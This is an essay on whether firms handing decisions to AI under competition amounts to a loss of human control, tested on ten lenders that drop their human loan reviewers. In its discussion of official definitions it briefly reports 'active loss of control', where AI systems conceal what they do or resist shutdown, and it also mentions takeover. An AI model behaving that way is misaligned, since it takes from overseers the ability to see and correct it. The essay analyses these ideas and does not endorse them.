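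Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral reasons can make a choice non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond may feel that no alternative to jumping in is acceptable. Colburn doesn't want to call the rescue non-voluntary, so he counts only serious harm to the person choosing, or to people whose well-being they treat as their own. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, her reply to his paper of the same title, accepts his point about beliefs but argues that the moral character of the options matters too. Consider a minister who lets an AI system direct missile defences because she believes many citizens would otherwise die in an attack. She may be in no danger herself, so on Colburn's version she probably acts voluntarily. Olsaretti's version better fits the ordinary view that she had no acceptable alternative.

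A more general objection is that this definition classes some choices people are glad to have as non-voluntary. A patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die acts non-voluntarily, yet her surgeon can rely on her consent. Olsaretti can reasonably reply that she uses the definition to decide who should bear the consequences of a choice, and doesn't claim that a non-voluntary choice is invalid. She also recognises Bernard Williams's sense of the word, in which an act is voluntary if a person does it intentionally and after deliberating. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship act voluntarily in Williams's sense but not in hers. The same is true of the tenth lender's directors, which explains why "they chose it" and "they had no choice" can both sound right.

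### One key for ten people

Nozick and Olsaretti look at one person's choice at a time. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen showed that a group can be unfree even when each of its members is free. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them can pick it up and leave, but the door then closes for good behind that person. Each is free to leave as long as nobody else goes for the key, but they cannot all leave. A group suffers what Cohen called collective unfreedom when its members cannot all do something, even if any one of them could.

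Cohen was thinking of workers who escape wage labour by, for example, opening a shop. He believed there were more such opportunities than workers trying to take them, so each worker was free to leave the working class, although not all of them could. George Brenkert challenged this argument, and Cohen defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985).

Part of this applies to the lenders. Suppose enough borrowers would pay extra for human review to support only one careful lender. Any of the ten could become that lender, but the other nine could not then follow. As in Cohen's example, it would be a mistake to cite the one careful lender as proof that the rest could have done the same.

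The example applies even better to the rewards of delegation. Any one of the ten lenders could gain by being the only one to drop its reviewers, but they cannot all gain this way. This weakens the argument that because delegation benefits those who delegate, it must be a successful use of control.

The parallel fails on the point most important to the loss-of-control reading. In Cohen's room, only one person can leave, whatever the group agrees. The lenders are in nearly the reverse position. Each may be unable to hold back alone, but they could all keep their reviewers together and break even. They lack an agreement, as in the collective-action reading. Cohen's definition also concerns what is impossible, whereas nine of the ten lenders faced only a cost when they decided.

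### Domination without a dominator

The tenth lender's directors may still feel forced to act, although no person is forcing them. Marx described this feeling in factory owners in *Capital Volume One* (1867). He thought overwork did not depend on whether an owner was kind or cruel, because competition imposed "external coercive laws" on every owner.

His evidence included an 1863 petition in which twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law on working hours for children and others. They wrote that they deplored the existing conditions but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. An agreement in Blackburn, Lancashire, shows why they might have thought so. When cotton became expensive, the mill owners there agreed to run shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The richer owners used the fall in output to expand at the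 expense of the smaller ones, who then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help fund the campaign.

These owners do seem to have wanted restraint that they could not adopt alone, since they asked for a law that would bind them too. Other claims to have no choice were less convincing. The Sandersons, a steelmaking firm, said that ending night work would leave expensive machinery idle and waste fuel in the furnaces, but Marx pointed out that some manufacturers already worked only by day. When a firm says it must delegate to AI, it is similarly useful to check whether any of its competitors survive without doing so.

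In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), the political theorist William Clare Roberts builds on Marx's account and places him in the republican tradition, in which people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master never interferes. In *Dismantling Domination*, an interview with Polychroniou about the book, Roberts explained that capitalists depend on the market just as workers do. Capitalists must act as they do, or more effective ones will replace them. Each person's livelihood depends on many other people's decisions, which they can neither predict nor control, and Roberts calls this impersonal domination.

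On this view, going along with the market does not show consent. Suther (2024), in *Marxism as Idealism*, a response to Roberts, summarises his position as the claim that the oppressed do not agree to their servitude, because the organisation of production makes it necessary. Bruno Leipold's *Citizen Marx* offers a similar reading. According to Spectre's *Marx’s Republican Communism*, Leipold thinks Marx extended republican ideas from the arbitrary power of individuals to power that works through property and market forces.

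The republican philosopher Philip Pettit models domination on the relation between a master and a slave, so there must be someone who dominates. It is hard to find anyone who dominates the tenth lender. None of its nine rivals can give it orders, and they didn't drop their reviewers to hurt it. Pettit regards free exchange in a competitive market as a good example of people not dominating each other, because prices there result from everyone's choices.

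Other republicans think Pettit is too relaxed about this. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, as Pettit holds, then the spread of markets leaves most people in the world dominated. *Slavery with extra steps* (2024) tries to extend Pettit's theory to market relations, arguing that they do the same specific harm as slavery in a different way. It bases this extension on Pettit's own idea of discursive control, which is roughly a person's standing to take part in reasoned discussion with others.

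The disagreement is about what makes domination bad. If it is bad because it puts people at the mercy of another person's will, Pettit is right that there must be a person who dominates. If it is bad because people have no say in decisions their lives depend on, a crowd of strangers can cause that harm without meaning to. But a drought can also ruin people who have no say in it, so anyone who takes the second view has to explain how a market differs from a drought. The best answer is that a market consists of human decisions, which laws can change. This brings the argument close to the collective-action reading, because the complaint becomes that people could change the rules together and have not.

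The pottery firms' case also supports that reading. Parliament brought potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864, a year after the petition. Competition had taken some control from the owners, but they could still ask for a law and get one. Competitive pressure is not new, so if competitive delegation to AI is a more serious loss of control than theirs, it must be because it is harder to reverse.

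### Those who decide and those who live with the result

People did choose every step, but very few people were involved. If a market has ten lenders with eight directors each, eighty people decide how the whole market checks its loans. The reviewers who lose their jobs, the borrowers whom the models misjudge and the citizens whose taxes pay for a rescue after a crash have no part in the decision.

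Nozick would reply that being affected by a decision doesn't give someone a right to a say in it. His example is the conductor Arturo Toscanini, whose orchestra depended on him for its income. Most of the players would have lost good jobs if he had retired, but Nozick thought it obvious that they had no right to vote on whether he did. This is a good answer to a reviewer who claims a veto over any change at the lender, but a weaker one to citizens who bear the risk of a crash. Nozick accepts that some ways of affecting people violate their rights, and exposing strangers to large losses seems closer to those than retiring does.

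Pressure on the people who decide doesn't protect the people below them either. In *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, Arnold argues that market pressure forces owners to maximise profit, so they must often use their power against their workers' interests. He concludes that owners dominate their workers even where employers compete for staff and everyone receives an unconditional income. An owner's power can be arbitrary in Arnold's sense even when the market leaves the owner no discretion, because he means that the power fails to follow the interests of the people subject to it. His argument also avoids Pettit's objection, because a worker's employer is an identifiable agent.

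Workers under pressure do make choices, but these may be poor evidence of what they want. In 1848 the British factory inspector Leonard Horner and his staff questioned 10,270 men in 181 factories, and about 70% of the workers they examined favoured a ten-hour day. Most of those working longer hours said that they would rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would immediately take their places if they refused. Their conduct alone would have suggested that they preferred the longer day.

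Borrowers can lose options in a similar way without anyone consulting them. While only one lender has dropped its reviewers, an applicant who distrusts its model can go elsewhere. Once all ten have, she must accept an unchecked decision or go without a loan. If she needs the money to keep her home, she accepts non-voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense, even if every lender acted voluntarily. Most citizens who suffer from a crash have made no relevant choice at all, so the fact that the lenders chose freely does not mean those citizens accepted the risk. A democratic government can claim somewhat more authority to choose for its citizens, but not for the citizens of other countries that its decisions endanger.

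### Giving control away freely

Even those who decide can freely make a choice that takes away their control. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom cannot allow people to sell themselves into slavery, while Nozick thought a free system would allow it. On either view, a person who freely made such a sale would no longer control their own life.

The first lender to drop its reviewers acted voluntarily by every standard discussed here, provided it had the right to drop them. It could have kept them and stayed in business, and its directors knew what they were doing. The decision was a use of control, as the exercise-of-control reading holds. Once its nine rivals have followed, the lender can no longer restore its reviewers alone and survive, even though it dropped them freely.

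Conversely, a lender might hand its loan decisions to a model only to stay in business, yet keep enough experienced staff to overrule the model or stop using it. Its lack of acceptable alternatives may matter in deciding whom to blame, but it would have more control over its lending than a rival that delegated freely and kept no one who could make loan decisions.

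## What it means to have control

A lender that delegates decisions to an AI model under competitive pressure, but keeps staff who can overrule it, seems to have more control than one that delegates freely and keeps no such staff. What that control consists of depends on the definition. Some definitions require only that people can correct or stop an AI system. Others require that people can get what they want, or that they could have got a different outcome.

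To compare the definitions, suppose all ten lenders have dropped their reviewers and house prices have not yet fallen. Each lender can still change its loan model's settings or switch the model off. No lender can afford to bring its reviewers back alone, but all ten could afford it if they acted together.

### Official definitions

Official documents mostly treat loss of control as something that happens between people and an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Under the report's definition, people lose control when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible.

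The ten lenders don't fit this definition well. They can halt their models, and a model that only estimates who will repay isn't general-purpose AI. A lender could use a general-purpose model instead, but the danger of a crash would be the same.

The report also distinguishes two kinds of loss. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine people's control, for example by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight of AI decisions, although no AI system is working against them. The report's first edition, from January 2025, named competition as one cause of passive loss, because companies and governments may delegate more than they otherwise would in order to stay ahead of rivals. This describes the ten lenders almost exactly. But the 2026 edition's section on loss of control covers only active loss, and the report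 mentions passive loss only in a footnote and a glossary entry.

Passive loss is also hard to reconcile with the report's definition of control. If control is an ability, a lender that never checks its model but could stop it at any time still has control and isn't using it. One answer is that people can't correct mistakes they don't notice. A lender that dismisses its reviewers notices fewer mistakes and can correct fewer, so it has less control even if control is only an ability.

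The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more narrowly. The European Commission released the code in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's definition, which covers cases where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible sources of risk the code lists, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all concern the model itself rather than competition between the firms that use it. Under this definition, each lender keeps control as long as it can direct its own model, however dangerous the ten models are together.

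*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives chosen delegation the clearest recognition. The paper, which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore, explicitly includes passively ceding control in its definition of loss of control. It adds that control could also be lost gradually as AI systems acquire more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

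But they count something as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining it. The lenders have a path, since all ten could bring back their reviewers at the same time. This path may not be clear, though, because nobody has proposed an agreement and each lender would gain by breaking one. Whether someone sees a loss of control or a failure of collective action depends on whether they think the path is clear.

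Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found so little agreement among existing definitions that they proposed three degrees of loss of control instead of one threshold. They ranked events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They based these degrees on twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity and persistence.

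Stix and her co-authors leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, so their scale doesn't directly cover a slow handover of decisions, though they do describe how one might begin. Economic and strategic pressure leads people to give AI systems more resources and permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could cause loss of control. They have far more advanced systems than loan models in mind, but the ten lenders are in a similar position because they have made the market vulnerable by dropping their reviewers. If the models' shared mistake then causes a crash, it might count as a deviation or as bounded loss of control, depending on the damage.

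### Steering, alternatives and capacity

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more general definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone flying a model plane controls it if she can make it climb, dive or turn as she likes, and she loses control when it flies out of radio range. A controller has to want something, so the wind that carries the plane away doesn't control it.

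On this definition, each lender controls its own model, because it can make the model stricter or more generous, or switch it off. No lender controls the market, because none can get the other nine to bring their reviewers back. The models don't control the market either, because they have no desires. This supports the collective-action reading's claim that control was never lost *to* anything. It also means that nobody controls the market, much as nobody is steering the plane.

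Dennett's definition sets no limit on what A may have to give up to exercise control. The tenth lender can bring back its reviewers if it is willing to go out of business, but it would be odd to call that full control over how it lends.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Sally is driving a car with a second set of controls for an instructor. She decides to turn right, and the instructor does not intervene. If she had tried to go left, he would have made the car turn right. Sally has *guidance control* because the car turns right as a result of her own decision, which she made in a way that responds to reasons. She lacks *regulative control*, which would require the power to make the car go somewhere else.

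The last lender to drop its reviewers resembles Sally. Its directors study the figures and act for their own reasons. If they had kept the reviewers, investors would have closed the lender, and the market would still have had no human review. The directors have guidance control over their decision but no regulative control over whether anyone in the market checks loans.

Much of the dispute about competitive delegation arises because people mean different things by control. People who say that the lenders used their control usually mean guidance control, while those who say the lenders lost it mean regulative control over the market. Fischer and Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control, and philosophers later drew on their account for the standard of meaningful human control. But people might want more from control than moral responsibility. A population that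 willingly takes the only option open to it has guidance control, but could still reasonably complain that it can't choose a different one.

Engineers tend to ask whether a controller can cope with whatever happens. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby set out his law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. He also showed that if any single response leads to a different result for each disturbance, the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

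Suppose a lender faces twelve kinds of trouble, such as forged payslips, the closure of a large local employer or a fall in house prices. If its reviewers have twelve suitable responses, the lender may be able to reach the same acceptable result in every case (12/12 = 1). If it has dismissed the reviewers and can only leave the model running or switch it off, it will get at least six different results (12/2 = 6), and at most one of them can be the result it wanted.

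Ashby's law can also support delegation. A loan model may detect thousands of patterns that no reviewer would notice, and respond to each within seconds. A lender with a good model could have far more control over everyday problems than it had with human staff alone. It has less control over the kinds of problems that the model gets wrong, which are also the ones that would hit all ten lenders at once.

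Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering in which a controller keeps a system within set limits. Control is lost when the system leaves those limits, whether or not anyone chose the steps that led there. They stress that an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. The same could be true of the lenders' models, which may do what each lender asked while the market becomes unsafe. But someone has to set the limits and act when the market approaches them. No one does that for the ten lenders, and Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller to future work.

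### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues start from what people want rather than from the AI system. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody can control whether they reach a goal that is impossible, such as travelling faster than light, or that depends on luck, such as winning the lottery without cheating. The goal also can't be something that is certain to happen anyway, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise.

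In this account, an *entity* is whoever sets the goals, and can be a person, a company or even a loose community of researchers. A *system* is whatever the entity uses to achieve its goals. For a delivery company, the system includes lorries and drivers, and the drivers are also entities with goals of their own. An entity is in control if it meets four conditions.

1. It can set goals and reset them when they fail or stop being useful. A jobseeker might apply elsewhere, for instance, or retire early.
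2. Its system has a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and then senses again. To decide well, it needs a good model of its surroundings.
3. Its system has requisite variety in Ashby's sense, and actually uses it. A powerful heater won't keep a room warm in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year won't either.
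4. Its goals fit together. Lower-level goals have to serve higher-level ones, and people who share a goal must not work against each other.

Suppose one of the ten lenders wants its loans to survive a fall in house prices. It can still set that goal. But its control loop is worse, because reviewers used to notice the model's mistakes and the lender now learns of many of them only when borrowers stop paying. It also has fewer ways to respond because it lacks experienced staff, and its goal of cutting costs conflicts with its goal of lending safely. So it has probably lost control over how well its loans would survive such a fall. If the goal is only to cut costs, the lender easily meets all four conditions.

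For Chin and colleagues, control is relative to a goal, and goals come at different levels. Deciding a single application is operational, choosing how to check such decisions is tactical, and staying solvent for decades is strategic. A lender can give up direct control of individual applications while keeping control of its solvency, and good delegation usually works this way. The ten lenders have a more serious problem because they have put the higher-level goal at risk.

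Control is also relative to a person or group. The directors wanted cheaper lending and got it. An applicant who wants a person to check her application could once choose a lender that offered this, but now she can't. The regulator may still be able to achieve its goals by writing a new rule. Saying that "humans" kept or lost control in this market leaves out these differences.

This relativity is useful because it shows that the exercise-of-control and loss-of-control readings can both be right about different goals. But it also creates a difficulty, because Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as plausible and reliable. If competition makes safe lending impossible for a single lender, the lender could give up on safety, aim only to survive the year, and be in control again. Similarly, people could stay in control of their lives by wanting less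 and less.

Chin and colleagues offer a partial answer. They count it as a failure of control to be unable to set goals in a particular domain, or to replace productive goals with unproductive ones. A lender that no longer considers safe lending has arguably failed in both ways. But that verdict depends on which goals the lender *ought* to be able to set, and the definition gives no criterion for deciding this.

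### Losing control to nobody

Chin and colleagues' framework shows two ways people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. AI can reduce people's ability to respond to events, for example when staff lose their skills or a company dismisses workers it turns out to need. AI can also increase the number of things people have to respond to. For example, judges could lose control of their court if they received so much fake evidence made with AI that they could no longer decide cases properly.

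The ten lenders, who have already dismissed their reviewers, could face both problems. If applicants then started using AI to produce thousands of convincing but false applications, the lenders could no longer tell good applicants from bad ones and would lend to people whom none of them wanted to fund. The applicants would only want loans, and their AI systems would have no plan for the market.

This weakens one argument for the collective-action reading. The lenders could have lost control even though nobody gained it, just as a pilot can lose control of an aircraft in a storm without the storm gaining control of it. A stronger argument for that reading is that the lenders could still act together, which the pilot can't do with the storm.

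A more serious objection is that people cannot lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues mention Lee (2021), who makes this argument about humanity and AI. The market was safer when all ten lenders had reviewers, but each lender may have kept its reviewers only to protect itself. No one aimed for a safe market or had the means to achieve one. In that case, dropping the reviewers ended a fortunate side effect rather than anyone's control over the market. The objection fails if a regulator was watching the market and could have stepped in. It also does not address what individual lenders and applicants lost.

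Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense is common and long-standing. Some readers will think this makes the definition too broad, since bad weather and a clever competitor can also stop people from reliably achieving their goals. Breadth isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that "loss of control" no longer implies anything like a catastrophe. Anyone who uses the phrase this way still has to say which goals are at stake and how bad it would be to miss them. Chin and colleagues also leave game-theoretic situations, in which the result depends on several parties' choices, to later research, so their framework doesn't yet cover the situation the ten lenders are in.

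### Three kinds of disempowerment

Control is closely related to power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates several things that people might mean by losing power to AI, beginning with two kinds of power. *Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. *Power to* is the ability to do a broad range of things oneself. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers them, but one party's power to do things needn't reduce anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients who recover.

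Bales then describes three forms of disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, including to get food and shelter or form social connections. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence the course of civilisation, whether through a democracy or a single dictator.

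The lenders' models don't themselves dominate anyone, because they have no interests to serve. If anyone holds illegitimate power over applicants, it is the lenders. A crash could incapacitate people in a limited way if they lost their homes or savings. Losing human oversight of one loan market is far too small a change to disenfranchise humanity, but losing it in thousands of markets and public offices might.

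Disenfranchisement is the closest match to what worries people about competitive delegation. Like the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it can happen to people who live comfortably and are not incapacitated. Someone who thinks such people are still in control probably takes control to mean the power to live well, while someone who disagrees probably takes it to mean influence over the future.

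Bales concentrates on takeover, in which AI systems seize power, so his arguments don't show that competitive delegation would have these effects. He mentions that AI might spread into so many areas that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or shape, which he calls a form of disempowerment but sets aside. He also notes that many AI systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity even though none of them aimed to. Competitive delegation would resemble this more than a takeover.

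### Control through others

Ezio Di Nucci argues in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that people often delegate to gain control. The paradox is that they introduce a new technology because it will do a task more reliably than they can, and then fear that it will take control away from them. He finds a similar tension in representative democracy, where voters delegate power to politicians to get better government and then feel powerless. He thinks a better understanding of delegation would help with both problems.

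Much ordinary control works through other people. The delivery company that Chin and colleagues describe chooses routes and offers bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers. It would probably deliver fewer parcels if it tried to direct every turn. Some social theorists go further and doubt that anyone can command a political system or public debate. Watson and Brezovec (2025) think that outsiders can only disturb such systems and should adapt to how they work. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions and watching how a system responds is a form of control, as long as it reliably leads to the results people want.

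A lender that adopts a more accurate model may therefore gain control over how many of its borrowers default in a normal year, and defenders of the exercise-of-control reading are right to count this as a real use of control. But while the delivery company would soon notice if its parcels stopped arriving, and could then change the routes or hire other drivers, the ten lenders may learn nothing from their models about the danger of a crash until it happens. Indirect control depends on such information at least as much as direct control does, because the person in charge isn't there to see what goes wrong.

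More control isn't always better either. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that control can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile, and that its value depends on what is being controlled. According to Chin and colleagues' summary, he considers self-control usually good but control over other people often bad, as in slavery. Bales similarly notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control. If a lender's managers used to reject applicants out of prejudice, those applicants might have good reason to welcome a model that the managers couldn't easily overrule.

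Others think losing control is bad in itself. Barrett and colleagues cite Gomez (2025), who treats losing control over an AI system as a psychological harm whatever else happens. The two views are compatible if losing control over one's own life is a harm and losing control over someone else's often isn't. Either way, showing that competitive delegation causes a loss of control isn't enough to show that it is bad, because one also has to know who lost control and over what.

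### The ten lenders under each definition

These verdicts apply after all ten lenders have dropped their reviewers but before any crash.

| Definition | Whose control | Control of what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, active loss | Anyone's | General-purpose AI systems | No loss, because the models undermine nobody |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, passive loss | People's | Decisions and important social functions | Loss, if lending is important enough |
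| EU code of practice | Humans' | A model | No loss while each lender can direct and stop its model |
| Casper and Mindermann | Humans' | Advanced AI systems | Loss only if the lenders have no clear way back |
| Stix and colleagues | Society's | AI systems that can cause harm | Vulnerable, but no loss yet |
| Dennett | Any agent's that wants something | Whatever the agent can steer | Each lender controls its model and nobody controls the market |
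| Fischer and Ravizza | The person's who acts | An action and its outcome | Guidance control over each decision, no regulative control over the market |
| Ashby | Any controller's | Results when trouble strikes | Perhaps more control in ordinary years, less in a crash |
| Chin and colleagues | Any person's or group's | Its own goals | Control over costs, but probably not over safety |
| Bales | Humans' | Their lives and civilisation's course | No domination by AI, and at most a small step towards disenfranchisement |

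## When an organisation can still take a decision back

A bank manager who lets a loan officer approve loans normally stays in control of the lending. If too many of his borrowers default, she can correct him, take the difficult cases herself or give the job to someone else. She keeps that control only if she notices the errors, understands them, has an alternative to the officer, can bear the cost of switching to it, and has enough time to act before the losses become serious.

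These conditions usually hold because the manager and the officer are alike. She may well have done his job once, so she can read a file and see what he missed. He handles perhaps twenty applications a day, so his mistakes build up slowly. Other people can also do his job. None of this is guaranteed when an AI model replaces the officer.

Revocability is the practical ability to take back a delegated decision without unbearable losses, which is different from the legal right to do so. A lender's board can vote at any meeting to stop using its loan model. But if nobody at the lender can judge an application any more, the vote would stop the lending without returning it to people. Laws tend to secure the right more firmly than the ability. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems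 to give oversight to competent, trained people. The Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

### Fading skills

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Bauer (2026), in *The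 Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the drop and that the journal article carries a correction.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between this final rate and the rate before AI.

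Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may regain the lost skill some time after they stop using AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, because some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase and trainees tend to improve anyway. In both countries, though, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. A lender that dismisses its reviewers ends their practice, so the Norwegian result is less reassuring in its case.

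Randomised trials of people doing short tasks have also found losses, though what the people lost is less clear. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave one group an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems and a second group no help. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The group that had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the other group, and skipped nearly twice as many.

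That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the assistant could help weak participants reach three. When they repeated the experiment and tested everyone's ability beforehand, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, it was 13 points (76% against 89%).

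People don't forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes, so these gaps probably reflect lost effort more than lost skill. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so it's unclear whether the effect would last until the next day. In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed from those who asked for hints to begin with.

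The evidence about learners is more worrying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse in a later exam without it. An organisation might therefore keep its veterans' skills for years and still lose its ability to work without AI when they retire, because their replacements never learned the job.

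### Why a sensible organisation lets this happen

Gan and Gan show in a mathematical model that an organisation may let its reserve of skill run down even if it foresees the consequences. In the model, people and an automated checker both look for errors, and the organisation pays to keep its people in practice. The better the checker, the fewer errors additional human skill prevents while the checker is working. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8% of errors in normal operation and one with the best catches 99.3%. But the second organisation stops paying for practice. When the checkers first fail, it catches only 21.5% of errors, while the first organisation still catches 75.0%. The gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods because the second organisation starts retraining at once. Real organisations may do better or worse than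 the model.

A lender could also keep its reviewers but find that they approve whatever the model recommends. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how people rely on AI advice even when their own judgement would be better. Better AI can make this worse. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed alert and improved with practice.

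Paying reviewers to be careful becomes more expensive for the same reason. Suppose checking an application takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, she always finds an error if she checks, and the lender pays her a bonus whenever the final decision is right. Checking only helps her when the model is wrong. If the model errs in 10% of cases, the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile for her. If it errs in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be at least $100, and if it errs once in 10,000 cases, at least $10,000. The lender would owe this bonus on almost every application.

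Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as AI becomes more accurate. According to a summary by Wharton, the business school where Bastani and Cachon teach, a rational firm may delay adopting AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that an employer who wants effort from a person may invest less in the AI's reliability. Competitive pressure would keep most firms from delaying or buying worse AI, so many would probably rely on AI entirely.

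The paradox depends on how the firm pays its reviewers. A lender could slip invented applications with known errors into the queue and reward reviewers for finding them. Reviewers would then see errors regularly, however good the model was. This would keep them alert, but it might not prepare them for kinds of errors that nobody had thought to include.

Practice has a similar problem. Bauer calculates the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant as

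*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn from its failures and *γ* is how fast unused skill fades. As failures become rarer, the share rises towards 100%. Bauer puts it at 75% for software development, where he assumes that AI fails in 30% of cases, and 92% for radiology, where he assumes 10%. A firm that left this much work to people would lose most of what it saved by using AI.

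But this result assumes that people learn only when the AI fails, and some industries practise in other ways. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and operators rehearse abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. These rules apply to every plant, so no plant can save money by letting its operators fall out of practice. A lender that adopted such a rule alone would bear a cost that its rivals avoided.

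### Departed staff, rebuilt work and faster rivals

Once experienced staff have left, switching off the AI doesn't bring them back. *AI Debris* (2026) describes organisations that remove a system expecting their old abilities to return, but find they are short of skilled people and of knowledge that nobody wrote down. The usual performance figures may not show this loss in advance. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that reduce their experienced staff can keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover when something breaks.

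A promise to retrain people later doesn't help with decisions that someone has to make before the training is finished, so the remaining staff have to cover the gap. Suppose new reviewers become useful only after four quarters, and the lender loses 10% of its existing reviewing ability each quarter. In the fourth quarter, it has 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of what it started with. By Gan and Gan's arithmetic, a lender that always needs ten capable reviewers must therefore start with about fourteen.

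One reason firms keep too few such people is that skilled staff can leave for a rival. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm that gives up some output now to keep its workers involved and preserve skills it may need when AI fails. The risk of losing workers makes the firm invest less in their skills when they care little about learning on the job. If they strongly prefer jobs that teach them something, however, firms may compete for them by leaving them more of the work. Competition can therefore sometimes protect revocability, mostly where workers are already highly skilled.

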